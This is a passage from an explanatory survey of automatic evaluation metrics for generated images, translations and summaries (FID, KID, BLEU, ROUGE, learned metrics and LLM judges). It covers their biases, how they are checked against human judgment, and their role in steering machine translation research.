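If two sets of pictures come from the same source, the true FID between them is 0. FID can't be negative, so any chance difference between the sets raises the measured value. When Chen compared two sets of real CIFAR-10 photographs, the FID was 24.3 with 2,000 photographs in each set and 2.0 with 25,000.

Chong and Forsyth (2019) showed in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* that this bias differs between generators, so it can distort comparisons. The bias is about K ÷ N, where N is the number of generated images and K depends on the generator. In our single-feature example, if a generator's outputs follow a bell curve with spread s and we know the real data's mean and spread exactly, K is about s² + s/2. K is therefore about 0.5 for the generator with too little variety and 3 for the one with too much. Both have a true FID of 0.25, but with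 50 outputs each they would score 0.26 and 0.31 on average, so the less varied generator would look better.

Chen found the same tendency in real image features. Chen used sets of 200 images and reduced the variety of one set by either a small or a large amount. The larger reduction got the worse FID score in only 27 of 100 comparisons, fewer than the 50 expected by chance.

Chong and Forsyth also trained two GANs of the same design and found that which one had the lower FID depended on N. They propose calculating FID at several sample sizes between 5,000 and 50,000 and plotting the results against 1/N. The points lie close to a straight line, and extending it to 1/N = 0 estimates the FID for an infinite number of images, which they call FID∞. They tested this method by using 50,000 images to predict the FID of 100,000, and the predictions were accurate.

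Chong and Forsyth advise researchers never to compare generators by ordinary FID. That is probably too strict when the scores are several points apart and come from 50,000 images each, but a lead of a few tenths of a point could easily come from the bias. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed an artificial case with 2,048 features in which FID computed from 50,000 samples reliably gave the wrong ranking. Repeating the measurement doesn't expose the bias. In Chong and Forsyth's tests, FID at 50,000 images varied by only about 0.05 between runs, so a biased score can look precise.

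The Inception Score has the opposite bias. A small sample makes the class mix look less even than it is, which lowers the score.

Very small sets are worse still, because 2,048 or fewer images aren't enough to estimate the full covariance matrix. *Preserve to Compress* (2026), a paper on image compression, reports FID for two larger collections but not for a popular set of 24 photographs, which yields only 192 overlapping patches.

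### Resizing and compression

Inception v3 takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, so software has to resize pictures of any other size. To shrink a picture properly, a program averages all the original pixels that fall within each new one. Some widely used programs average only a small fixed neighborhood for each new pixel and skip the pixels between neighborhoods, which leaves jagged edges and noisy textures.

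Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, measured how the method of shrinking images affects FID. Their reference was a set of real faces shrunk with a proper method. They then shrank the same real faces, and faces generated by StyleGAN2, in various ways and compared each result with the reference.

| How the second set was shrunk | FID of the same real faces | FID of StyleGAN2 faces |
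|---|---|---|
| Same proper method | 0 | 2.98 |
| Another proper method | 0.64 | 4.03 |
| PyTorch's default method | 4.36 | 7.45 |
| No averaging at all | 7.43 | 10.67 |

When real faces are shrunk with PyTorch, a popular software library, and compared with the same faces shrunk by a different method, they get a worse FID than StyleGAN2's faces do when the real and generated images are shrunk the same way. Such a mismatch can happen when one group publishes the statistics of the real images and another group shrinks its generated images with different software. Recent methods typically differ by less than 1 FID point on this data set.

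Shrinking real and generated images with the same method removes most of the problem. StyleGAN2's faces then score 2.98 with the proper method and 2.75 with PyTorch's. The gap is larger on MetFaces, a smaller set of faces from artworks, where the scores are 65.3 and 57.5. PyTorch's lower scores are not more accurate, because its method destroys detail, probably including some that distinguishes real faces from generated ones.

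File formats also affect FID. Parmar and colleagues saved real faces as JPEG files at quality 75, the default in a common Python library. People could not see the difference, but the FID between the compressed and uncompressed faces was about 21. Compression can also improve a score. One generator was trained on church photographs that were already JPEG files, but it had not fully learned to imitate the traces of compression. Compressing its output lowered its FID from 4.00 to 3.48.

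In two of the tests in "On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation", the resizing method changed which generator, or which stage of training, had the best FID. The paper introduced clean-fid, a program that does for FID roughly what sacreBLEU does for BLEU. It standardizes the resizing method and supplies precalculated statistics for common data sets.

### The reference set and the feature extractor

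FID depends on which real images are used as the reference. For ImageNet, researchers normally use the training images. Yang and colleagues compared these with 50,000 real validation photographs and got an FID of 1.68, part of which is presumably sample-size bias. Many recent generators score lower, although their pictures are still clearly distinguishable from real ones. According to *FeaTok* (2026), FID no longer tracks sample quality below 1.68. FID also can't penalize copying when the training images are the reference, because a generator that reproduced them all would score close to 0.

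Researchers use different precalculated statistics even for the same data set. *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (2026) reports FID on ImageNet with one set of statistics but monitors training with a separate evaluator, whose Inception distance "is not the official FID". The network can also vary. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) uses one version of Inception for ImageNet and another for CIFAR-10. This does no harm within the paper, since nobody compares scores across the two data sets, but a reader comparing them with another paper's scores needs to know which version each paper used.

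Researchers can also replace Inception with a different feature extractor. Inception learned to sort photographs into ImageNet classes, so its features may miss flaws that don't affect that task. Yang and colleagues calculated the same distance with Inception and five newer networks. Since the raw values differ by orders of magnitude, they divided each network's distance by its distance for real validation photographs and averaged the six ratios, which gives the real photographs a score of 1.

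This changed some rankings. The generator Drift-L had a better FID than VAR-d30 (1.43 compared with 1.97) but a worse average ratio (10.51 compared with 6.70). None of the existing generators in the comparison had a ratio below 3, though most had beaten or come close to the validation photographs on FID. Scoring well on the average is harder than scoring well on any single network, but the average depends on which six networks go into it and still reduces each set of images to a mean and a covariance, so only human judgment can settle which ranking is better.

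### KID, a kernel-based alternative

Bińkowski and colleagues proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) to avoid FID's sample-size bias and its reliance on fitted Gaussians. It uses the same Inception features but compares pictures in pairs. A *kernel* is a formula for how similar two pictures are. For pictures with features x and y:

k(x, y) = (x·y ÷ d + 1)³

Here x·y multiplies the matching features and adds up the results, and d is the number of features, normally 2,048. KID combines three averages of this similarity:

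KID = average between generated pictures + average between real pictures − 2 × average between a generated and a real picture

If the two sets come from the same source, the three averages are equal apart from chance, and KID is about 0. The calculation leaves out the similarity of each image to itself, which would inflate the first two averages. KID is therefore unbiased at any sample size, and chance can push it slightly below 0. When Bińkowski and colleagues compared CIFAR-10's training and test images, KID was practically 0 with 2,000 images, while FID was still about 8.1 with 10,000.

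The power of three in the kernel means that KID also detects lopsidedness, which FID misses. With a single feature, the formula works out to

KID = 3a² + 3b² + c²

where a, b and c are the differences between generated and real data in the average value, the average square and the average cube. Suppose again that the real data have mean 0 and spread 1, and follow a bell curve. A generator that outputs 2 one-fifth of the time and −0.5 otherwise also has mean 0 and spread 1, so its FID is 0. But its average cube is 1.5 instead of 0, which gives a KID of 2.25. The generator that outputs only +1 or −1 still gets a perfect score, because its average cube is 0 too. As Chen notes, KID can't detect any difference that leaves all of these averages unchanged.

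KID also has trouble detecting lost variety in small samples. In Chen's test with 200 images per set, it ranked the larger loss as worse in 64 of 100 comparisons, which is better than FID's 27 but not much better than chance.

KID uses the same features as FID, so it is just as sensitive to careless resizing. When Parmar and colleagues shrank the same real faces with PyTorch, the KID was 0.0043, more than eight times the score of StyleGAN2's faces under matched resizing. KID was still not widely used in 2019, which Chong and Forsyth attributed to its relatively high variance.

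## Checking the four metrics against human judgment

A formula can look sensible and still fail to track quality, so researchers check metrics against human judgment. The results vary widely. In a 2003 study, BLEU gave the higher score to the better of two translation systems in 95% of comparisons. In a much larger 2021 study, it did so in about 75%. The choice of systems, texts and judges probably explains most of that gap.

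### How the check works

A thorough check has five steps:

1. Collect outputs from many systems for the same inputs, and have people judge them without knowing which system produced which.
2. Decide whether the metric has to compare whole systems or single outputs.
3. Calculate the correlation between metric scores and human judgments, or count how many pairs the metric puts in the same order as the judges.
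4. Remove any system that is far better or far worse than the others, and calculate again.
5. Repeat the calculation with only the best systems, since those are usually the ones that people need to choose between.

Many published checks stop after the third step. The following example shows why that is risky:

| System | Metric score | Average human rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 30 |
| Q | 30 | 71 |
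| R | 31 | 72 |
| S | 32 | 69 |
| T | 33 | 70 |

The correlation between metric score and rating is 0.99 across all five systems. Without P it is −0.6, so among the four usable systems a higher score tends to go with a lower rating. Counting correctly ordered pairs is less misleading here. The metric orders six of the ten pairs correctly, but four of those six involve P, which people could reject without a metric.

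Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found that outliers like P often led translation researchers to falsely confident conclusions about a metric. Their rule for finding outliers uses the median human rating, which is 70 here, and the median distance from it, which is 1 point. Multiplying that distance by 1.483 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. P lies 27 of these units from the median, and no other system comes close to the cutoff of 2.5. Mathur and colleagues also warned that a correlation among only a handful of systems is unstable, whether the systems are good or bad. A low figure in the fifth step is therefore a reason to collect more data before giving up on the metric.

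But counting pairs treats a tiny difference like a large one. Since 2024 the WMT conference has used *soft pairwise accuracy* instead. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes this measure as rewarding a metric for reaching the same statistical conclusion as the judges. For each pair of systems, the organizers calculate one p-value from the human scores and another from the metric's scores. Each p-value measures how easily chance could explain one system's lead over the other. The metric's credit for the pair is 1 minus the difference between the two p-values. If the human scores give strong evidence that one system is better (p = 0.02) and the metric's scores give somewhat weaker evidence (p = 0.10), the credit is 0.92. A metric that cannot separate the systems at all (p = 0.50) still gets 0.52, so a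 score near 0.5 means that the metric is uninformative.

When WMT tests metrics on single outputs, it compares only translations of the same source text. Otherwise a metric could score well just by tracking which texts are harder to translate.

### BLEU's early results

BLEU's correlation with human judgment in its original test stays high even without the two human translators, who scored far above the machines. Papineni and colleagues reported that the English-speaking judges rated the second-best machine system 0.326 points above the worst, and the best another 0.114 points higher. The systems' BLEU scores, from worst to best, were 5.3, 8.3 and 9.3. The correlation for these systems alone is above 0.99, which is encouraging but based on only three data points.

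A much larger test followed in 2003, when Coughlin's *Correlating Automated and Human Assessments of Machine Translation Quality* compared BLEU with 124 human evaluations that Microsoft had commissioned over two years while developing its translation system. Each evaluation usually had six or seven raters, who scored about 250 translated sentences from 1 (unacceptable) to 4 (ideal). Across all 124 evaluations, BLEU correlated with the average ratings at 0.81. Coughlin judged this correlation too weak for tracking small improvements when the test sentences change from one evaluation to the next.

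In each pair of evaluations, Microsoft's system and a competitor or older version translated the same sentences. BLEU did much better here, giving the higher score to the system the raters preferred in 59 of 62 pairs. In two of the other three, the systems' average human ratings were nearly tied, differing by less than 0.01. The size of the difference in BLEU scores also correlated with the size of the difference in human ratings, at 0.85. Using the same sentences for both systems removes variation in how hard the texts are, which is why researchers still compare BLEU scores only on a shared test set.

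However, the raters did not read the source text. They compared each translation with a single human reference, often in a technical field they didn't know, and BLEU used the same reference. Coughlin suggested that people in this position fall back on something like counting matching phrases. If so, the raters and BLEU agreed partly because they used similar methods, and their agreement is weaker evidence that either measured translation quality.

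Most of the texts were also computer manuals and support documents, whose editors enforce consistent wording. A single reference works better when there are few acceptable ways to phrase a sentence. Eight of the evaluations used Canadian parliamentary debates, where wording varies much more, and the correlation for those was −0.13. Eight evaluations are too few to establish that BLEU fails on debates, but they are a reason to be cautious about applying the result for manuals to other kinds of text.

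Coughlin reported an even higher correlation, 0.993, for sets of more than 500 sentences. To form these sets, Coughlin sorted sentences by how many of their words matched the reference, which is one of the four precisions that make up BLEU. The sets therefore covered a far wider range of scores than real systems do, so the correlation is not a good guide to how well BLEU would separate two similar systems.

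Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) found a more serious failure in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*. They examined seven entries in a 2005 Arabic–English evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Humans rated one entry much higher than its low BLEU score would predict. English speakers had helped produce that entry by choosing among machine-translated phrases and editing the result. The other six came from fully automatic systems of the same general type, most of which had been tuned to BLEU. The squared correlation between BLEU and the human adequacy ratings was 0.14 with all seven entries and 0.87 without the edited one.

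Removing an outlier raised the agreement here but destroyed it in the example with system P, so researchers need to look at what they are removing. The edited entry was unusual, but people liked it, and a team relying on a metric that misses this would turn away from a better method.

Callison-Burch and colleagues then compared two statistical systems, which learn from translated texts, with Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules. BLEU greatly underestimated Systran relative to the human ratings. They concluded that BLEU is suitable for comparing versions of one system, or systems that work in similar ways, but not systems with very different designs.

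### BLEU against learned metrics

By 2020 researchers could score outputs with a *learned metric*, a neural network trained on human ratings, instead of counting shared words. COMET, one of the best known, takes the source, the translation and the reference, and predicts the rating a person would give.

*To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi et al., 2021) tested how well machine translation metrics can guide a company's decision about whether to release a new version of its system. The study used 2.3 million human judgments of single sentences, covering 4,380 systems, and counted how often each metric ranked a pair of systems in the same order as the judges. COMET agreed with the judges on 83.4% of pairs and BLEU on 74.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so BLEU was clearly useful, but it chose the wrong system in about a quarter of pairs. Kocmi et al. argued that relying solely on BLEU had held back better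 models and led to bad release decisions.

This is far below Coughlin's 95%. The judges in 2021 compared translations with the source text, while Coughlin's judges, like BLEU, compared them with a reference. The newer systems were also better and probably closer together in quality, and the data covered over 100 languages instead of a handful.

The following year's WMT evaluation of metrics, *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task: Stop Using BLEU* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022), made the recommendation in its title. Judged against professional translators' error annotations in three language pairs, the best learned metric ordered 85.0% of pairs of translation systems correctly, compared with 70.8% for BLEU. Learned metrics also performed well across different kinds of text, which answered a common worry that they would work only on text like their training data.

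### The reversal at WMT25

The results from 2025 complicate this advice. Lavie and colleagues tested 48 automatic methods in 16 language pairs, with translations from about 20 systems in each. The table gives averages for selected methods over the 14 pairs that had references. The third column compares the systems again after the organizers removed those that had probably been tuned to automatic metrics.

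| Method | Whole systems | Whole systems, tuned ones removed | Single outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref, using OpenAI's o3 model | 0.846 | 0.840 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4, prompted as a judge | 0.833 | 0.834 | 0.352 |
| chrF, which counts shared runs of characters | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25, a learned metric | 0.711 | 0.756 | 0.530 |
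| COMET-22, a learned metric | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| COMETKiwi-22, a learned metric without references | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.484 |
| *Control that sees only the translation* | *0.572* | *0.684* | *0.494* |
| *Control that sees only the source* | *0.509* | *0.495* | *0.193* |

Large language models (LLMs) were best at comparing whole systems, even with only a short prompt and no training for the task. More surprisingly, BLEU and chrF, which don't account for meaning, beat learned metrics that had outperformed them for years.

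Part of the explanation is that some teams had tuned their translation systems to COMET or similar metrics, which inflated those scores without a matching gain in quality. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025) that the system with the best automatic scores in all but one language pair did considerably worse with human judges. When Lavie and colleagues removed such systems, COMET-22 gained 0.06 and BLEU did not change.

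That only brought COMET-22 level with BLEU, so tuning can't explain why it lost its earlier lead. The organizers also replaced soft pairwise accuracy with a simple count of correctly ordered pairs, and the scores barely changed. They suggest other possible causes: deliberately difficult texts, segments that were long paragraphs instead of sentences, fewer segments, and more varied languages. COMET-22 was trained on ratings that WMT collected between 2017 and 2019, so the new data may have been very different from its training data. Nobody has yet separated these causes. Until someone does, the advice to drop BLEU is safest for the kind of data on which researchers first tested that advice.

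The two controls help interpret the figures for single outputs. The source-only control gives every translation of a text the same score, so it can be right only when the human scores are also tied, and its 0.193 presumably reflects how often they were. The other control uses the translation but neither the source nor a reference, so it cannot check whether the meaning is right. It still scored 0.494, slightly above GPT-4.1.

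This probably makes the LLM judges look worse than they are. WMT's measure for single outputs allows nearly equal scores to count as ties, but it can't separate identical scores. A judge that gives many identical round scores therefore loses credit wherever people saw a small difference. Even so, the best result for any method was 0.558, not far above the control. A team can't count on any of these methods to identify the better of two translations of a paragraph.

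### References, failures and score differences

Most of these metrics compare a translation with a reference, so a weak reference can make their scores less reliable. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs in which people had rated the reference above every system with pairs in which it ranked near the middle. Where the references were weak, system-level agreement with human ratings was about 0.15 lower for BLEU and chrF and 0.04 lower for COMET-22, which also uses the source text. It was higher for several LLM judges that ignored the reference. The two groups consist of different languages, which could account for some of the difference, but it is hard to explain without reference quality why agreement was lower for methods that depend heavily on the reference and higher for several that ignore it.

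Lavie and colleagues also tested whether metrics could detect complete failures, which they defined as translations that a person scored below 10 out of 100. Some systems had written Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task called for Cyrillic, and others had produced a mixture of languages when asked for Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. An automatic filter had not flagged these systems, so they reached the human evaluation. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of failures that a method detected with the share of its detections that were correct.

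| Judge | Serbian | Bhojpuri | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second human annotator | 86% | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 39% | 54% |
| Claude 4 | 73% | 61% | 49% |
| COMET-22 | 42% | 30% | 44% |
| BLEU | 18% | 39% | 35% |

People did best when any reader of the language would notice the failure at once. In Icelandic, where wrong-language output was not the main problem, the two LLMs predicted the first annotator's verdicts slightly better than a second person did.

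A third analysis measured how large a lead has to be before people notice it. Across the 14 language pairs, a lead of 0.87 BLEU points was usually statistically significant, meaning that the same system would probably score higher on a fresh sample of similar text. But the lead had to reach 3.0 points before there was an 80% chance that human judges would also find a significant difference. For GPT-4.1, which scores out of 100, the two thresholds were 1.5 and 6.1. Readers may well see no improvement, therefore, when a paper reports a significant gain of one BLEU point. Lavie and colleagues offer these thresholds as a rough guide and warn against using them to skip significance tests or human evaluation.

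### WMT26

The newest figures come from the October 2026 conference in Budapest. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces the organizers' results for the eight language pairs that WMT prioritized.

| Method | Whole systems | Single outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU, which is BLEU on word fragments | 0.885 | 0.566 |
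| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

LLM judges now lead at both levels, and for single outputs the lead is large. Their gain over 2025 is harder to measure because the evaluation changed along with the models. The 2026 figures for single outputs are correlations between score differences, which give credit for judging the size of a gap as well as its direction. In its task description, WMT (2026) also announced a new version of the human annotation procedure. People had previously translated the references from scratch, but for 2026 the organizers planned either to have people correct machine translations or to generate references automatically. A corrected machine translation keeps much of the machine's wording, so metrics that reward similarity to the reference may favor systems that resemble the one that produced it.

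At the system level, chrF is only 0.03 behind the best LLM, although it needs no neural network and uses almost no compute. It also remains ahead of COMET-22, as it was in 2025, so the earlier result was not specific to that year.

Tencent tested its own judge, TransRubric, which has an LLM list and grade a translation's errors before scoring it. Using Gemini 3.6 Flash, TransRubric averaged 0.832 over the two levels, compared with 0.830 for the official entry that used the same model. The choice of model evidently mattered far more than the added procedure, since another judge in the comparison, which used the older Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 0.697, below both chrF and spBLEU.

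### Summaries

In Lin's original tests, several versions of ROUGE correlated closely with human coverage scores from the Document Understanding Conference for single-document summaries, and less closely for multi-document ones. But a metric can predict how well a summary covers a reference without measuring whether the summary is coherent or true.

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2021), in *SummEval*, examined those qualities separately. Sixteen systems summarized 100 news articles, and three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the facts in the article. The researchers then compared the metrics' rankings of the systems with the experts' rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A tau of 0 means that a metric ordered half the pairs as the experts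 did.

| Quality | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Consistency | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Fluency | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Relevance | 0.41 | 0.24 |

Ignoring ties, ROUGE-1 ordered about 76% of pairs of systems correctly for consistency, similar to BLEU in translation, but only about 62% for coherence. ROUGE-L was close to chance on coherence, even though it accounts for word order. These figures are uncertain because they come from only 16 systems, so small differences between metrics mean little.

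The systems in *SummEval* were mostly trained on the same news data, so their summaries resembled the references in style. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) compared BRIO, a model trained on thousands of news summaries, with GPT-3, which was given only an instruction and did not share the references' style. Human readers clearly preferred GPT-3's summaries, even though their ROUGE scores were well below BRIO's.

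This resembles BLEU's failure with Systran 16 years earlier. In both cases, a metric worked reasonably well within one family of systems but undervalued a system built differently. The references in the news data are short highlights written by a website's editors, and a trained model learns to imitate their length and phrasing. ROUGE gives this imitation higher scores whether or not readers like it.

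LLM judges agree with people better than ROUGE does. In *G-Eval*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate the *SummEval* summaries from a description of each quality. Its ratings of individual summaries had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with the experts' ratings, compared with about 0.2 for ROUGE. But GPT-4 also scored summaries by GPT-3.5, a related model, higher than human-written ones, even where human judges preferred the human-written ones. If the same preference carries over to other models, an LLM judge could make the reverse of ROUGE's mistake by undervaluing text that doesn't sound like an LLM wrote it.

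Factual errors are especially hard to detect automatically. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) had experts mark unsupported statements in summaries by ten LLMs, then tested automatic detectors, including GPT-4o as a judge. Even the best detectors were right only about half the time. The researchers deliberately left out easy cases, using only summaries on which popular detectors had disagreed, so this figure understates how well the detectors do in general. The judges were also models from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. Still, the result shows that a good average correlation, like GPT-4's on *SummEval*, leaves room for many errors on the hard cases that matter most to someone relying on a summary.

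### Images

For images, researchers usually compare a metric's score for each generator with the human error rate in real-or-fake tests such as HYPE. FID scores conflicted with that error rate on StyleGAN's truncated faces, perhaps partly because FID is also sensitive to variety.

The largest comparison since then is by Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Flaws of Generative Model Evaluation Metrics and Their Unfair Treatment of Diffusion Models*. They collected images from 41 generators trained on four data sets, measured human error rates and compared them with 17 metrics. None of the metrics correlated strongly with the human results.

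Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, produced the images that people found hardest to tell from real ones. FID scores were systematically too favorable to GANs by comparison, so a researcher who used FID to choose between the two families could easily have picked the one with less realistic images.

Stein and colleagues traced much of the problem to the Inception network. They calculated the same distance with features from DINOv2, a newer network trained on a large and varied set of images without class labels, and the results agreed better with human judgment. Since the formula stayed the same, this suggests the features are a major cause of the disagreement. The DINOv2 version also measures both variety and realism, so it is less likely that FID disagrees with people only because it measures both.

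BLEU, ROUGE and FID were each unreliable on a new kind of system: Systran for BLEU, GPT-3 for ROUGE and diffusion models for FID. Checking a metric against human judgments of older systems gives little assurance that it will work on a new design, so a team testing one needs to collect new human judgments for it.

### How reliable the human judges are

All of these figures use human judgment as the standard, but different groups of people can judge differently. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in the output of leading WMT systems from 2020, with the whole document in view. The resulting ranking differed substantially from WMT's crowd-worker ranking. The professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine output, while the crowd workers had distinguished the two less well. Some automatic metrics agreed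 with the professionals better than the crowd workers did. Earlier studies may therefore have marked metrics down for disagreeing with crowd workers when the metrics were right.

*SummEval* found an even wider gap for summaries, with a correlation close to zero between the average ratings of experts and crowd workers. The crowd workers agreed with one another reasonably well, so checking their internal agreement would not have revealed the problem. The experts' agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 (on a scale where 1 is perfect) after they discussed and reconsidered the summaries on which their scores were far apart.

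At WMT25, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues gave every annotator for a language pair the same set of translations and measured how well their scores correlated.

| Translation from English into | Annotators | Time per segment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 40 seconds | 0.96 |
| Bhojpuri | 4 | 97 seconds | 0.85 |
| Ukrainian | 2 | 23 seconds | 0.64 |
| Russian | 6 | 68 seconds | 0.36 |
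| Japanese | 40 | 89 seconds | 0.28 |
| Chinese | 39 | 96 seconds | 0.23 |
| Maasai | 4 | 57 seconds | 0.17 |

The annotators for Chinese were bilingual professionals experienced in evaluating translations. They spent four times as long on each segment as the annotators for Ukrainian, but agreed with each other much less.

Outliers may partly explain the high agreement for Arabic and Bhojpuri. Many systems answered in standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, and annotators gave large numbers of translations scores near zero. Two people who agree only on which translations are in the wrong language will have highly correlated scores, as the metric did in the example with system P. Most Chinese translations were good, so the annotators had only fine distinctions to disagree about. An agreement of 0.96 in one language and 0.23 in another therefore doesn't show that the first group judged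 more carefully.

Low agreement between annotators also limits how well any metric can appear to do. Suppose that each annotator's score is the true quality plus independent random error of the same size. If two annotators correlate at 0.23, a perfect metric would correlate with either of them at only √0.23, or about 0.48. Averaging over hundreds of segments removes most of this error, which is one reason system-level agreement is usually much higher. Biases that the annotators share, such as overlooking errors when they are in a hurry, remain after averaging.

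By the same arithmetic, a metric can match people better than they match one another and still be imperfect. In this example, a second annotator has a correlation of 0.23 and a perfect metric would have 0.48, so a metric with 0.30 would beat the annotator but fall well short of perfect. Tencent reports a result of this kind. Ten annotators with degrees in English scored 651 translations between English and Chinese, and experts revised and averaged their scores to produce a standard. On average, the annotators ordered 54.7% of pairs in line with the standard. TransRubric ordered 59.9% correctly, a higher share than seven of the ten annotators did. This is a respectable result for TransRubric, but it mainly shows how noisy one person's scores are. *Hy-MT3* also calls the judge far more consistent than people, because its scores varied by 3.3 points between runs while the annotators' varied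 by 15.6. But this compares repeated runs of one judge with scores from ten different people, and a judge can make the same mistake in every run.

Human translations are no longer a safe upper limit on quality either. At WMT25, the human reference reached the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs, and for Russian it came between 9th and 11th of 19. Some systems may have translated better than the professionals WMT hired. But the annotators were marking errors, and Kocmi and colleagues note that this method can give a high score to a translation that has no technical mistakes but loses the author's voice. The professionals in Freitag and colleagues' study had ranked human translations clearly first in 2020, so some of the change since then is probably real progress. How much is unclear, because the language pairs and the annotation method also changed.

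A last problem is how systems were chosen for human evaluation. The WMT25 organizers could not afford to have people judge every entry, so for most language pairs they used a combination of automatic metrics to pick about 18. If those metrics wrongly ranked a good system near the bottom, people never judged its translations, and the mistake was left out of the figures on how well metrics agree with people. The published agreement could therefore be too high or too low, and finding out which would require human judgments of some of the rejected systems.

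## Using the metrics to steer research

In 2003, Coughlin wrote that automatic metrics were increasingly used "to drive progress in the field" of machine translation. Over the next two decades, scores rose, and both translations and generated pictures got much better. But computers also got faster and data sets larger, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement the metrics caused.

### The common task method

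Researchers used shared scores to steer their work before BLEU. *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's 2010 obituary of the IBM speech researcher, traces the practice to two attacks by John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories. In 1966 a committee under Pierce persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. In 1969 Pierce published a letter accusing speech recognition researchers of attracting money through glamour and deceit. In Pierce's view, each project was "an experience, not an experiment", and the researchers built elaborate systems that did little or failed in obscure ways.

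Jelinek, who joined IBM in 1972, led a group that compared algorithms using an automatically computed score on fixed training and test data. In 1986 Charles Wayne adopted this approach for a new speech recognition program at DARPA, the US defense research agency, where competing research groups used the same data and metric. Many researchers complained that the frequent tests felt like being back in kindergarten. DARPA kept the method anyway and later extended it to translation, summarization and other problems. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which opened in 1992, helped by supplying data that groups could share (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022, *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*).

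In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician Donoho breaks the method into three parts: public training data, competitors who all work on the same task, and a referee who automatically scores their entries on hidden test data. For DARPA's translation research, the National Institute of Standards and Technology prepared the hidden data and acted as referee.

A program can check a speech recognizer's output against a transcript, but a sentence has many good translations, so translation researchers needed a metric like BLEU before they could run quick automatic tests. With such a metric, a team changes its system, scores it on a development set (data reserved for such tests), and usually keeps the change if the score goes up.

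*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, is an example of this process. The transformer relies on *attention*, which lets a network draw on any part of a sentence directly, and it runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side. The researchers tried 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 heads, which gave BLEU scores of 24.9, 25.5, 25.8, 25.8 and 25.4, and used 8 in their standard model. They also used a training technique called label smoothing because it raised BLEU from 25.3 to 25.8, even though it made the model worse at predicting the next piece of text. They reported development scores for 20 configurations. Testing that many with people would have been very slow if each evaluation took weeks.

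The yearly WMT campaigns added a public ranking. *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)* (Bojar, Federmann and colleagues, 2018) reports that the organizers provided training data and had professionals translate new test sets of 2,000 to 4,000 sentences. They scored the entries automatically, but the official results came from people who judged the output without knowing which system had produced it. Translation teams could therefore use BLEU for everyday decisions and still have people judge their systems once a year, so those judges share any credit for the progress that followed.

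### Translation: from phrases to the transformer

In the early 2010s the leading translation systems were *phrase-based*. They learned translations of short word sequences from translated texts and pieced them together. Neural systems instead use a single network trained to translate whole sentences. The table shows scores on the WMT 2014 English–German test set.

| Year | System | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
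| 2014 | Phrase-based | 20.7 |
| 2015 | Neural with attention, eight models combined | 23.0 |
| 2016 | Google's neural system, eight models combined | 26.3 |
| 2017 | ConvS2S, another neural design, several models combined | 26.4 |
| 2017 | Transformer, one model | 28.4 |

The 2015 score comes from *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015), and the phrase-based score from *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016).

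Human ratings supported the move from phrase-based to neural translation systems. Google asked bilingual raters to score translations of 500 English sentences into French from 0 to 6. The phrase-based system averaged 3.87, Google's combined neural models 4.46 and human translators 4.82, so the neural models closed about 62% of the gap to human quality. BLEU had risen from 37.0 to 40.35. In six other tests, on sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, Google's neural system closed between 58% and 87% of the gap. Google described this as a roughly 60% reduction in translation errors, but the raters had scored whole sentences rather than counting errors.

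Independent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017) counted errors and found 54% fewer in a neural system's output than in a phrase-based system's. It also notes that in 2016, WMT's human judges rated neural systems significantly above phrase-based ones in 8 of the 9 language directions where neural systems competed.

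The evidence for the transformer was weaker at first. Vaswani and colleagues reported BLEU scores but no human evaluation. Their English–German score of 28.4 was 2.0 points above the best earlier result. Post's tests suggest that unclear BLEU settings alone could account for most of that lead. By the WMT25 organizers' rough guide for newer systems, people often fail to notice a 2-point lead. For English–French, the paper's abstract and results table give 41.8, but its text gives 41.0. The lower score would put the transformer slightly below the best earlier combination of models, which scored 41.3.

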